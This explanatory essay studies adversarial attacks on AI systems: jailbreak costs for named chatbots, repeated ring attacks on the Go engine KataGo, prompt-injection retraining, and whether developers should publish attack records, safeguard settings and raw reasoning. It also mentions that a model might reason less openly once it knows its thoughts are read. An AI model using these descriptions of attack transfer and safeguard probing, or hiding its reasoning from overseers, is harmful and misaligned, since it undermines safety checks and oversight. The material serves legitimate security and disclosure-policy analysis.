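One model took around five hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' deliberate investment in measures such as separate filters, rather than to the models' growing intelligence. In a public contest that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan, models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

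The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This is close to the previous year's seven hours, but the model and probably the subject were different, so the two figures don't establish a trend. The six hours also exclude the team's years of practice and its stock of earlier attacks, so a newcomer with identical access would need longer.

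The cost of an attack varies even more between companies. FAR AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated in July the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The researchers tested all four models under the same conditions, so differences in access can't explain the gap. The $14,000 is a lower bound only for the attacks they tried, and a better attack might cost less.

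A month earlier, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, had reported a successful attack on one of the two models that withstood attack here. Both reports can be true, because a jailbreak may work on a few requests without being reliable across a whole field, and Anthropic could have strengthened the safeguards between June and July. At the other extreme, *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unaltered on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so an attacker did not need to search for a new one.

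## When the target changes after it has been studied

An adversary's knowledge of a target stays useful only while the target keeps behaving the same way. Game records show only how the recorded version played, and a jailbreak saved last year may no longer work if the developer has since retrained the model. Retraining can remove a flaw by accident, and a developer who has seen an attack can also train the system specifically to withstand it.

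Such a repair may stop only the attack that the developer saw, or it may remove the whole class of failures behind it. If it stops only that attack, someone who understands the attack still knows where to look for the next one. Wang and colleagues removed a whole class of failures when they barred KataGo from passing early, because it could no longer lose that way. KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones has been much harder to remove.

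### Flaws that belong to one version

All of KataGo's past networks are public, so researchers can check how long a flaw lasts. Wang and colleagues tested the ring-capturing program at many stages of its training against three versions of KataGo, all playing without search. In its early stages, the program could beat a very early KataGo but did poorly against two later versions. Once it could beat the latest version, it also beat one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not the very early one. The flaw it ended up exploiting was therefore present through most of KataGo's training, unlike the one it exploited at first.

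However, a failed attack doesn't prove that the flaw is gone. The program that discovered the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones, had trained against the December 2023 version. It won no games against the 2022 version, even when that version had only four visits per move. Yet when KataGo's developer, David Wu, examined older networks, he found that they misjudged the same positions (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*). The older versions probably had the blind spot too, and the program had not learned how to lead them into it. Likewise, if an adversary's saved attack fails on a new version, that version may still have the blind spot, but the adversary may need a different way to lead it there.

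### Training on positions from the attack

Wu began fixing the ring problem in December 2022. He started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-made positions with a ring attack already under way, so that the network would learn how such positions turn out. Go players kept finding other arrangements of rings, and adding those gradually raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

The original attack soon stopped working. Against a May 2023 version of the target, it won none of 50 games at 32 visits and 119 of 2,050 (6%) without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacking program further, for about half as long as its original training, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, in a slightly different way.

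Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later versions, which they estimate had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much of this special training as the May 2023 version. The table gives the computing time for each attack, in days on one V100 chip.

| KataGo version | Training added to make the attack | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022, before the repair | 2,223 days, from scratch | 97% | – |
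| May 2023 | 1,155 days | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 1,098 days | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 293 days | 75% | 56% |

The paper's introduction reports that retraining the old attack restored its win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. It doesn't state how much KataGo searched in those games, so the results in the table are a better guide to an engine at full strength.

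The attacks on the last two versions both started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 version. Someone who had kept that program needed only 293 more days of computing to beat KataGo a year later, although the attack took 3,671 days of training in all. Nobody trained an attack on the May 2024 version from scratch, so it isn't clear how much computing the old program saved. The win rates probably rose because the attack improved, so they don't mean that the repair made KataGo worse. The attack made for the May 2024 version also beat the December 2023 version more often than its predecessor did, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%.

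Each repair worked well against the attacks it targeted. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attack and from the ring attack on the December 2023 version. By May, that ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But the new ring attack, which used a larger ring, still succeeded.

A person who understands one of these attacks can handle the others. The rings differ in size, in how many liberties they have and in whether the stones inside them can survive, but the defence is nearly always to capture the inner group in time. KataGo doesn't seem to generalise in this way. Large rings are still rare in its ordinary training games, and the hand-made positions cover only the arrangements that someone has already found.

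### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each repair covers only attacks already seen, a developer could try to generate every attack in advance. Tseng and colleagues tested this, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo and the original ring attack. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the new KataGo.

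Each time, KataGo at 256 visits soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, and it stayed resistant to earlier attackers. But it rarely won every game, even against opponents that play Go badly. Every attacker still captured rings. One built a very large group inside the ring, and the last built a small diamond of stones.

The final attacker beat the final KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. This is a severe test, because the attacker had practised against every intermediate version. The researchers therefore trained another attacker that had never seen those versions, starting from an early stage of the original program, before it had learned to capture rings. The new attacker still found a ring attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended KataGo.

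That percentage understates how much computing the attack took relative to the defence, because the defended KataGo's total of 28,296 days includes 21,681 for training the original engine. The defence added about 6,600 days, nearly all of them spent training attackers for KataGo to practise against, and the new attack's 1,401 days are about 21% of that. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Defending against a known attack takes little computing compared with finding the next one, and a developer who wants to stay ahead has to do both.

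The defence made it harder to build an attack that works against deep search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits instead of 512, the first new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. A second new attacker, which started from the finished ring program, fell from 91% to 5%. The original attack still won most of its games against the undefended KataGo at 10 million visits. The defence hardly helped when KataGo used little search. At 256 visits, the first new attacker was winning more than 60% of its games after about 500 days of computing, sooner than the original attack had managed against the undefended engine.

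Only the attacker that had followed KataGo through all nine rounds could still beat it regularly when KataGo searched deeply. Access to the intermediate versions may have helped, since each one gave the attacker a slightly harder opponent to learn from. But this attacker had also trained about five times as much as the first of the newcomers. The newcomers might have found a strategy that worked against deep search if the researchers had let them continue, since the original ring program had improved little for several hundred days of computing before it suddenly found one.

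Tseng and colleagues propose a measure for this kind of resistance, the least computing power that anyone needs to train an opponent that beats the target at a chosen rate:

$$R_p(\pi) = \min\{\,C(\alpha) : \Pr(\alpha \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p\,\}$$

Here π is the target, α is an attacker that uses no more computing per move than the target, and C(α) is the cost of training α. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum cost, because someone may find a cheaper method. The minimum also depends on the attacker's access to the target. At p = 0.5 the attacker has to win half its games, and an adversary with the target's weights can do that without any training by playing a copy of the target against it.

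The repair also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the defended version. Wu, who wants KataGo to be as strong as possible, has kept the share of special games far below 18%.

The last attacker also worked against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which it had never played, winning 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. That version had a different network design, and Wu had repaired it separately. The two repaired versions still had enough in common for an attack on one to work on the other.

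### A different kind of network

A developer might also replace the system altogether. Tseng and colleagues tested this with the vision-transformer engine mentioned earlier. The engine learned only from its own games, and they estimate it was slightly superhuman at 65,536 visits. The original ring attack, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the new engine at 512 visits. After further training against the new engine, the attack won 78% at 65,536 visits.

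This engine was a small project compared with KataGo. It took 563 days of computing, and the attack on it took more than four times as much, including the original attack. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much computing it would take to attack a transformer trained on KataGo's scale. It does show that an adversary who had studied only KataGo could start with a working, if weak, attack on an engine that shared none of its weights or games. The researchers also trained a conventional network in the same way, and the attack made for the transformer beat that one too. *ResTNet*, by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), combines the two designs, and Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable to ring positions.

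A second flaw also reappeared. Ryan Li, a professional, beat the transformer engine with a notoriously difficult corner opening called the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo had misplayed the same opening until Wu added positions from it to the training. The new engine had not trained on those positions and seems to have developed the same weakness. Li agreed to avoid the opening in their next game, and the engine won. Knowledge of repaired flaws can become useful again when someone builds a new system by the same method without the repairs.

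### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a great deal since the last version the researchers attacked. The first of a larger series of networks came out in May 2024, and KataGo announced stronger ones on its training site in March and April 2026. In May, KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) added experimental support for training transformers, and a transformer network followed that summer. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights in its announcement *Transformers are here*.

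None of these announcements mentions a test against ring attacks. They don't mention a new repair either, but that is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because the training site's news list also left out the positions that Wu added in December 2022 and February 2024. The published attacks only cover versions up to May 2024, so there is no public measurement of how well a retrained attack would work against KataGo today. The vision transformer experiment suggests that the new design alone would not remove the blind spot. But that engine was much weaker than KataGo's current networks and never trained on the hand-made ring positions.

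Since October 2025, KataGo has had a memory feature, off by default, for people who use it to analyse games. If the user explores a line far enough for KataGo to find a good move it had missed, KataGo can apply that discovery when the user goes back to an earlier position. This helps with blind spots that someone has already found.

### Repairs during a match

The attackers of the Go program KataGo worked on a frozen copy, and the repairs came months later. Tseng and colleagues suggest that updating the target while the adversary is still searching might be a better defence. IBM's team was allowed to alter its chess program Deep Blue between games in 1997, and the poker program Libratus routinely repaired itself between sessions.

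In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four professionals over 20 days. The professionals shared notes and looked for bet sizes that it handled badly. Libratus had worked out its basic strategy in advance for a limited set of bet sizes and treated any other bet as one of those. Each night it calculated proper responses to some of the missing sizes, choosing them by how often the professionals had used them and how far they were from sizes it already knew, according to *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus. It did not try to learn the players' own weaknesses. It won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

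The professionals' probing therefore revealed which parts of Libratus's strategy needed repair. An adversary who searches a private copy for weaknesses doesn't give the developer this information. But the match doesn't show how much the nightly repairs contributed, because the professionals never played a version without them. Libratus also recalculated its strategy in detail during the later betting rounds of each hand, which would have made it hard to exploit even without the repairs.

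### Old jailbreaks and updated models

Repairs to language models show much the same pattern as repairs to KataGo. When Nasr and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B retrained to resist prompt injections, a standard public attack almost stopped working. An adaptive search still succeeded on nearly every task, though it typically needed two to three times as many queries as before the retraining.

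Some jailbreaks keep working for a long time without any adaptation. Shen and colleagues found that months-old prompts still worked on GPT-4, and the public DeepSeek jailbreak also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These cases came to attention because the jailbreaks worked, so they don't show what share of old jailbreaks survive. Measuring that share would require trying one fixed set of jailbreaks on each successive version of a model, which none of these studies did.

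Even a low survival rate may be enough for an adversary with a large collection. If each of 20 saved jailbreaks has a 10% chance of surviving an update, independently of the others, there is an 88% chance that at least one still works. Whether they survive independently depends on how the developer repaired the model. If all 20 rely on the same weakness and the developer removes it, they fail together, and the size of the collection doesn't help. If the developer has only trained the model to refuse the prompts the developer knew about, the adversary's other prompts may all survive.

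An update can also bring an old weakness back. In the tests of Anthropic's models described earlier, a single persuasive message worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. An adversary who had given up on persuasion after trying it on Fable 5 would have had good reason to try it again on Fable 5.1.

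## Whether to publish outputs and evaluations

A developer that releases a model also decides what to publish about it. It can publish test scores, the test questions, samples of the model's answers, known attacks, descriptions of the safeguards, and the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The argument for withholding any of these has three premises:

1. The material helps adversaries find or exploit the model's blind spots.
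2. Adversaries couldn't cheaply get the same help by querying the model.
3. The help to adversaries outweighs what users, auditors and other developers would gain.

If any of them is false, the argument fails. A developer might still withhold the material for other reasons, such as protecting its users' privacy or its trade secrets.

### Six kinds of material

Published scores help adversaries least, though they can show which model to attack and how. For example, published results for Anthropic's models show that persuasion works far better on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. But an adversary could learn this from 50 attempts on each model, which would produce about five successes against Fable 5.1 and probably none against Fable 5. Most buyers can't easily run such tests, so they gain more from the published figure than an adversary does.

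Querying a model reveals its outputs but not the questions used to test it. Publishing those questions gives adversaries little help in finding a jailbreak, since anyone can write a harmful request, although questions about weapons might show readers which steps matter. The larger risk is that the questions get into a model's training data. The model can then do well on the test without being any safer elsewhere, which makes its blind spots harder to notice. Outsiders need to see some questions to judge whether a test measures what the developer claims, but a sample is enough.

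Ordinary records can help an adversary train an imitation of the model, which makes jailbreaks more likely to transfer, but if the model is a public chatbot, the adversary can buy the same material. The experiment that showed this effect used 52,000 answers, which would cost $390 at 500 tokens per answer (a token is a short piece of text) and $15 per million tokens. Published chats are also useful to outsiders such as Sheahan and Carroll, who used WildChat to estimate failure rates. Privacy is a better reason than security to withhold real conversations.

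The argument for withholding is strongest for attack records, because a working attack can save the next adversary nearly the whole search. Pelrine, for example, learned the ring attack on KataGo from game records, without repeating the years of computing behind it. Publishing a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 would give adversaries something that FAR AI's testers could not find for an estimated $14,000. Developers who need the attack to repair their models can get it privately. Withholding a jailbreak achieves little, though, if it is already circulating on forums.

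Descriptions of safeguards help adversaries moderately. Attacks on the defence MELON were more successful when the adversary knew its design, but the adversary learned most of what it needed through trial and error. Developers have good reason to publish a safeguard's general design, because nobody can judge a safeguard without knowing roughly how it works. They have much less reason to publish the score at which a filter blocks a message or the signs that lead them to close an account.

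A model's raw reasoning may show which features of a request led the model to treat it as suspicious, and an adversary could use this to disguise the next request. If the developer hides the reasoning, ordinary queries won't reliably reveal all of it. Auditors can use the reasoning to detect some failures, such as a model concealing its uncertainty, and the developer can share it with them without showing it to every user.

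| Material | Help to adversaries | Could they get it by querying? | Gain to others | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | Small: a hint about what to attack | Yes, with a few dozen attempts | Large: most buyers can't run the tests | Publish |
| Test questions | Small, but publication can spoil the test | No | A sample is enough to judge the test | Publish a sample and show auditors the rest |
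| Ordinary records | Moderate: material for an imitation | Yes, for a public chatbot | Large: outsiders can estimate failure rates | Publish if users' privacy allows |
| Attack records | Large: they replace the search | Only by repeating the search | Large, but developers can get them privately | Report privately and publish later |
| Safeguard descriptions | Moderate | Partly, by trial and error | Large for the design, small for exact settings | Publish the design and withhold the settings |
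| Raw reasoning | Probably moderate | Not reliably, if hidden | Mostly to auditors | Give it to auditors and publish excerpts |

### When secrecy works

These suggestions assume that adversaries can query the model freely. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) explains why this matters with the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser on the path. But a trespasser who jumps clear will walk around it the next time, and if one falls in, the rest of the group learns where it is. Someone may also post its location on the internet.

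Secrecy therefore works best when there are few attacks, each attack reveals little, and attackers don't talk to each other. Suppose that each attack exposes a hidden defence with probability ℓ, independently of the others, and that attackers share whatever they learn. The chance that the defence is still secret after n attacks is

$$S(n) = (1-\ell)^n$$

If ℓ is 1%, the secret has a 95% chance of surviving five attacks, but less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. A defender who moves the pit between attacks resets the count. Swire suggests moving it at unpredictable times, so that even a perfect map from the last attack is useless.

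His later article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders, which produces four cases, according to the summary on Cybersecurity Wiki. Open-source programmers assume that disclosure mainly helps defenders, who find and fix the faults, while armies assume that it mainly helps attackers. Swire calls the case where it helps both sides information sharing, and information that helps neither is effectively in the public domain. Attack records fit the information-sharing case, so the most useful option is to share them with the people who can repair the flaw, rather than publish them or tell nobody.

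A public chatbot is close to the worst case for secrecy. Anyone can try to break it with little effort, its replies show what worked, and people post successful jailbreaks online. The company running it can slow attackers down by limiting queries and closing accounts, but it can't stop them from sharing what they learn.

Hidden monitoring is an exception, even on a public system. Swire gives the example of a hidden camera, which can record an intruder without revealing that it is there. Similarly, a chatbot company that quietly logs suspicious conversations gives attackers little to learn from, whereas closing an account immediately after a forbidden request shows them roughly where the limit is. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) says secrecy helps surveillance so much because attackers learn so little from each attack.

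A bank might use a model to screen loan applications and let each customer apply only twice a year, under a verified name. An adversary would get few attempts, and a rejection would reveal little about its cause. Publishing 50,000 past applications with the model's decisions would give adversaries material they could not have collected by querying. The bank may therefore have reason to withhold ordinary records, even though such records are safe to publish for a chatbot. Kasparov had similarly few chances to learn about Deep Blue in 1997, when he played only six games against it.

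Dave Aitel, a security specialist, disputed Swire's model on a mailing list. He argued that anyone can run a program as often as they need to, so a hidden defence in software never has the advantage it would have against a first attack. Swire replied, in the exchange that Aitel (2004) quotes, that this isn't true of a program running on someone else's system. In AI, Aitel's point holds for a downloaded model, which anyone who has a copy can attack in private indefinitely, and Swire's holds for a hosted model whose owner controls the number of queries.

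Aitel (2004) also objected that people soon notice when a chair is stolen but may not notice when their computer is hacked. Anyone who relies on restricted access has the same problem. A bank that sees only two applications per customer may think nobody is attacking its model while an adversary makes thousands of attempts on a substitute model.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

People who favour openness often cite the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can replace a stolen key in minutes, but an army could need years to replace the cipher, and too many people know the design for it to stay secret. Swire observes that firewalls, packaged software and encryption all follow this pattern, with secret passwords and a widely known design.

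The principle is about what designers should assume the enemy knows. It doesn't imply that publishing a weak system makes it strong, or that designers must publish everything the enemy might learn. Publication helps when competent people examine the design and the owner can fix the flaws they find.

A language model's ability to refuse also has no equivalent of a key. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights, and the developer can't replace a small secret part to make old jailbreaks useless. Adding a secret doesn't solve this, as adaptive attacks usually beat both of the secret-based defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. An adversary doesn't need to learn the secret if it can find an input that the check doesn't catch.

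The principle still gives developers a sensible standard. If a general description of a safeguard would be enough to make it fail, the developer should assume that it will fail eventually. The principle also explains why it makes sense to keep test questions secret. Like a key, they are small and well defined, and the developer can replace them if they leak.

### Whether publication favours attackers more in AI

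The same disagreement arose over AI research in 2019, when OpenAI held back the weights of its larger GPT-2 language models because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and published it to show that delaying release was futile.

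In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that these conclusions depend on special features of software. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates install it on millions of machines. Software flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers may well find them without help.

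AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software that detects AI-generated speech might help in principle, but a company would have to monitor its calls and tolerate false alarms.

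Attackers can also use knowledge of a defence to improve their attack, for instance by training their systems against a detector. The developers of Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, used a detector to remove the articles it recognised, and the remaining articles were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the defenders are often large technology companies, which gain less from a published discovery because they could have made it themselves. They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

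They expect publication to help most the people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. The size of this group depends on the finding. Anyone can paste a saved jailbreak, so publishing one could help almost every would-be attacker who couldn't have written it. Publishing the ring attack on KataGo helped far fewer people, because only a good Go player can carry it out against the engine at full strength.

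Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with research that gives people new abilities, such as forging a voice, so their conclusion is harder to apply to flaws in a particular model. They count central control as a point in favour of disclosure, and a company can repair a hosted chatbot in one place. They also ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system". Years of repairs have not removed KataGo's weakness with rings, whereas OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. A hole in a filter is probably more like a software bug, and a mistake in what the network has learned is probably more like the problems that worry Shevlane and Dafoe.

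Some evidence from software also supports less openness than their comparison assumes. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. An older paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, questions whether finding and publishing flaws makes programs safer at all. Its data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a program at the same rate for years, as they would if it had too many to run out.

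Even if the most capable attackers, such as governments, don't need published research, Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should consider the whole population of wrongdoers, most of whom have less talent and computing power. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They say a researcher should ask what policy the whole field ought to follow, because if everyone used this excuse, nobody would hold anything back.

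Their framework deliberately leaves out the other benefits of publication, including scientific progress and public oversight of AI companies. Those benefits could justify publishing something that slightly helps attackers. Developers are not well placed to judge this alone, since secrecy can also spare them embarrassment. Swire argues that companies with monopoly power and government agencies tend to hide more than is best for society.

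### What developers publish and hold back

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a document that describes the model and how they tested it. System cards typically contain scores, results of safety tests, a few excerpts from the model's answers and a general description of its safeguards. They generally leave out working jailbreaks and the full sets of questions about dangerous subjects. This roughly matches the treatment suggested in the table above.

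Developers have disagreed more about whether to publish raw reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI said that for monitoring to work, it should not train the model's reasoning to follow company policies, and it did not want to show users reasoning that lacked this training. In January 2025, DeepSeek instead released R1 with both its reasoning and its weights open.

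Anthropic let users read the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but warned that attackers might use it to develop better jailbreaks. The company also speculated that a model might reason less openly if it learned in training that people would read its thoughts. Later Claude models condensed long reasoning into summaries. A summary protects the developer's methods and hides some clues from attackers, but an auditor who sees only the summary can't check what it leaves out.

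Competition also makes developers protective of ordinary outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on them. The accusation was about copying Claude's abilities, not finding its blind spots, but 16 million exchanges is about 300 times the number of answers that made an imitation model a better stand-in for its target when preparing jailbreaks. If a well-funded rival can collect that much through accounts, keeping a sample of chats unpublished won't stop it. A small group without thousands of accounts would gain more from a published collection.

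### Publication and redaction under the law

Developers no longer decide entirely for themselves what to publish. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

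The safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, sets very different disclosure rules for the regulator and the public. A developer that signs the Code must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market, and may redact the report only if national security law requires this. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, a description of the safeguards and their limits, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

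Random selection matters because a developer choosing its own examples could leave out the worst ones. But five samples reveal very little about rare failures, since a model would have to fail about 45% of the time for five samples to have a 95% chance of including a failure. The samples can help an official understand what a test involved and whether the scoring was reasonable, but an official looking for blind spots would have to request many more.

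The developer has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

California's SB 53 (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than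 $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An ordinary jailbreak therefore falls outside these assessments.

A Californian developer can redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can then at least see that something is missing and whether the stated reason is commercial or safety-related.

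New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. In the version of the amendment that the New York State Assembly (2026) printed in January, the rules on transparency reports and redactions are almost the same as California's, including the five-year requirement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents to the state, compared with 15 days in California.

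None of these rules requires developers to publish test questions, users' chats or raw reasoning. They differ mainly in who can check a redaction. The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted report from the start. California and New York leave the original with the developer, so an unjustified redaction could go unchallenged unless an official has reason to investigate. Both states do receive confidential summaries of large developers' assessments of the risks of using their models internally, and exempt those summaries from public-records requests.

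### Private reports and vetted testers

Attack records help both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets them first. Security researchers usually handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells whoever can fix the flaw and waits before publishing. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, including those found by AI systems. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model often has no equally clear way to report it.

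*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Only 64% had any channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 prominent reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Three let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most lacked structured fields for details developers need, such as the model version and whether the reporter used the website or another product.

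The larger problem is that one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports don't pass them on to other developers by default, so the finder has to report to each one separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Many people post the jailbreak on social media instead. Longpre and colleagues built a system, FLARE-AI, that can prepare one report for everyone affected, but when it launched in July 2026 it delivered reports to only a few organisations.

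Sending a report to more organisations also makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 22%. A finder can reduce this risk by first describing the attack in general terms and sending the working version only to developers whose models turn out to be vulnerable.

Developers can also show vetted testers sensitive material that they don't publish, such as a model's raw reasoning, full test questions and exact filter settings. The testers can then publish their conclusions without those details. Government testers already get access to filters and unrestricted models that the public doesn't have. The EU's Code encourages outside testing by requiring signatories to justify any decision not to use an independent external evaluator.

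However, a small group of approved testers can't replace everyone else. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, the participants together succeeded at every challenge that the automated search also attempted, but no single participant did. The developer may also prefer testers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Outsiders therefore need permission to test the public version of a model and a way to report what they find. Zhu and colleagues argue that people who do this in good faith should have legal protection.

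### When repairs are slow

Private reporting protects users only if the developer repairs the flaw before an adversary finds it independently. If such discoveries happen at random with an average of λ per year, the chance of at least one during T years of secrecy is

$$P = 1-e^{-\lambda T}$$

If adversaries would find the flaw once a year on average, the chance that one finds it is 22% within 90 days and 63% within a year. A developer that leaves a reported flaw unfixed for a year keeps its users unaware of a weakness that someone is probably exploiting.

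Software vulnerabilities often take months to repair. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) examined 1,417 security advisories and found that the median time from report to repair was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Some software owners, including Google, were faster. In 2026, the median for Google's Chrome browser was 36 to 45 days for outside reports and 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder.

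Those medians count only the flaws that somebody repaired. Before language models, outside maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of the reports that people sent them in bulk. Ordinary deadlines therefore work best when the recipient has the staff and motivation to act. They are less likely to help with an open model that volunteers maintain, or one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes flaws in software that connects language models to outside tools, which adversaries could read about before developers fixed them. Developers took an average of 37 days after the first public report to repair the flaws they fixed. The remaining flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when the study ended, and some of their developers had replied without fixing anything.

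Giving defenders better tools might shorten the delay. In 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compared how quickly participating and other vendors repaired flaws before and after the programme began. Repair times at participating vendors fell by an estimated 28% relative to the others, but the data are consistent with anything from a 54% reduction to a 13% increase. The comparison also covers only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed, so it could miss a growing backlog of unfixed flaws.

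A fixed deadline for publishing the flaw deals with part of this problem by giving the developer a reason to hurry. The finder can extend the deadline if a repair is nearly ready, or shorten it if adversaries are already using the attack. In the meantime, the developer of a hosted model can add a filter or switch off the affected feature, which is much faster than retraining.

Some blind spots, such as KataGo's weakness with rings, may outlast any reasonable deadline. Whoever finds such a flaw can publish the affected versions and the kind of situation in which they fail, but leave out the working attack. People can then avoid relying on the system in those situations. Adversaries also learn where to search, though people had noticed KataGo's trouble with rings before anyone is known to have won reliably by exploiting it.
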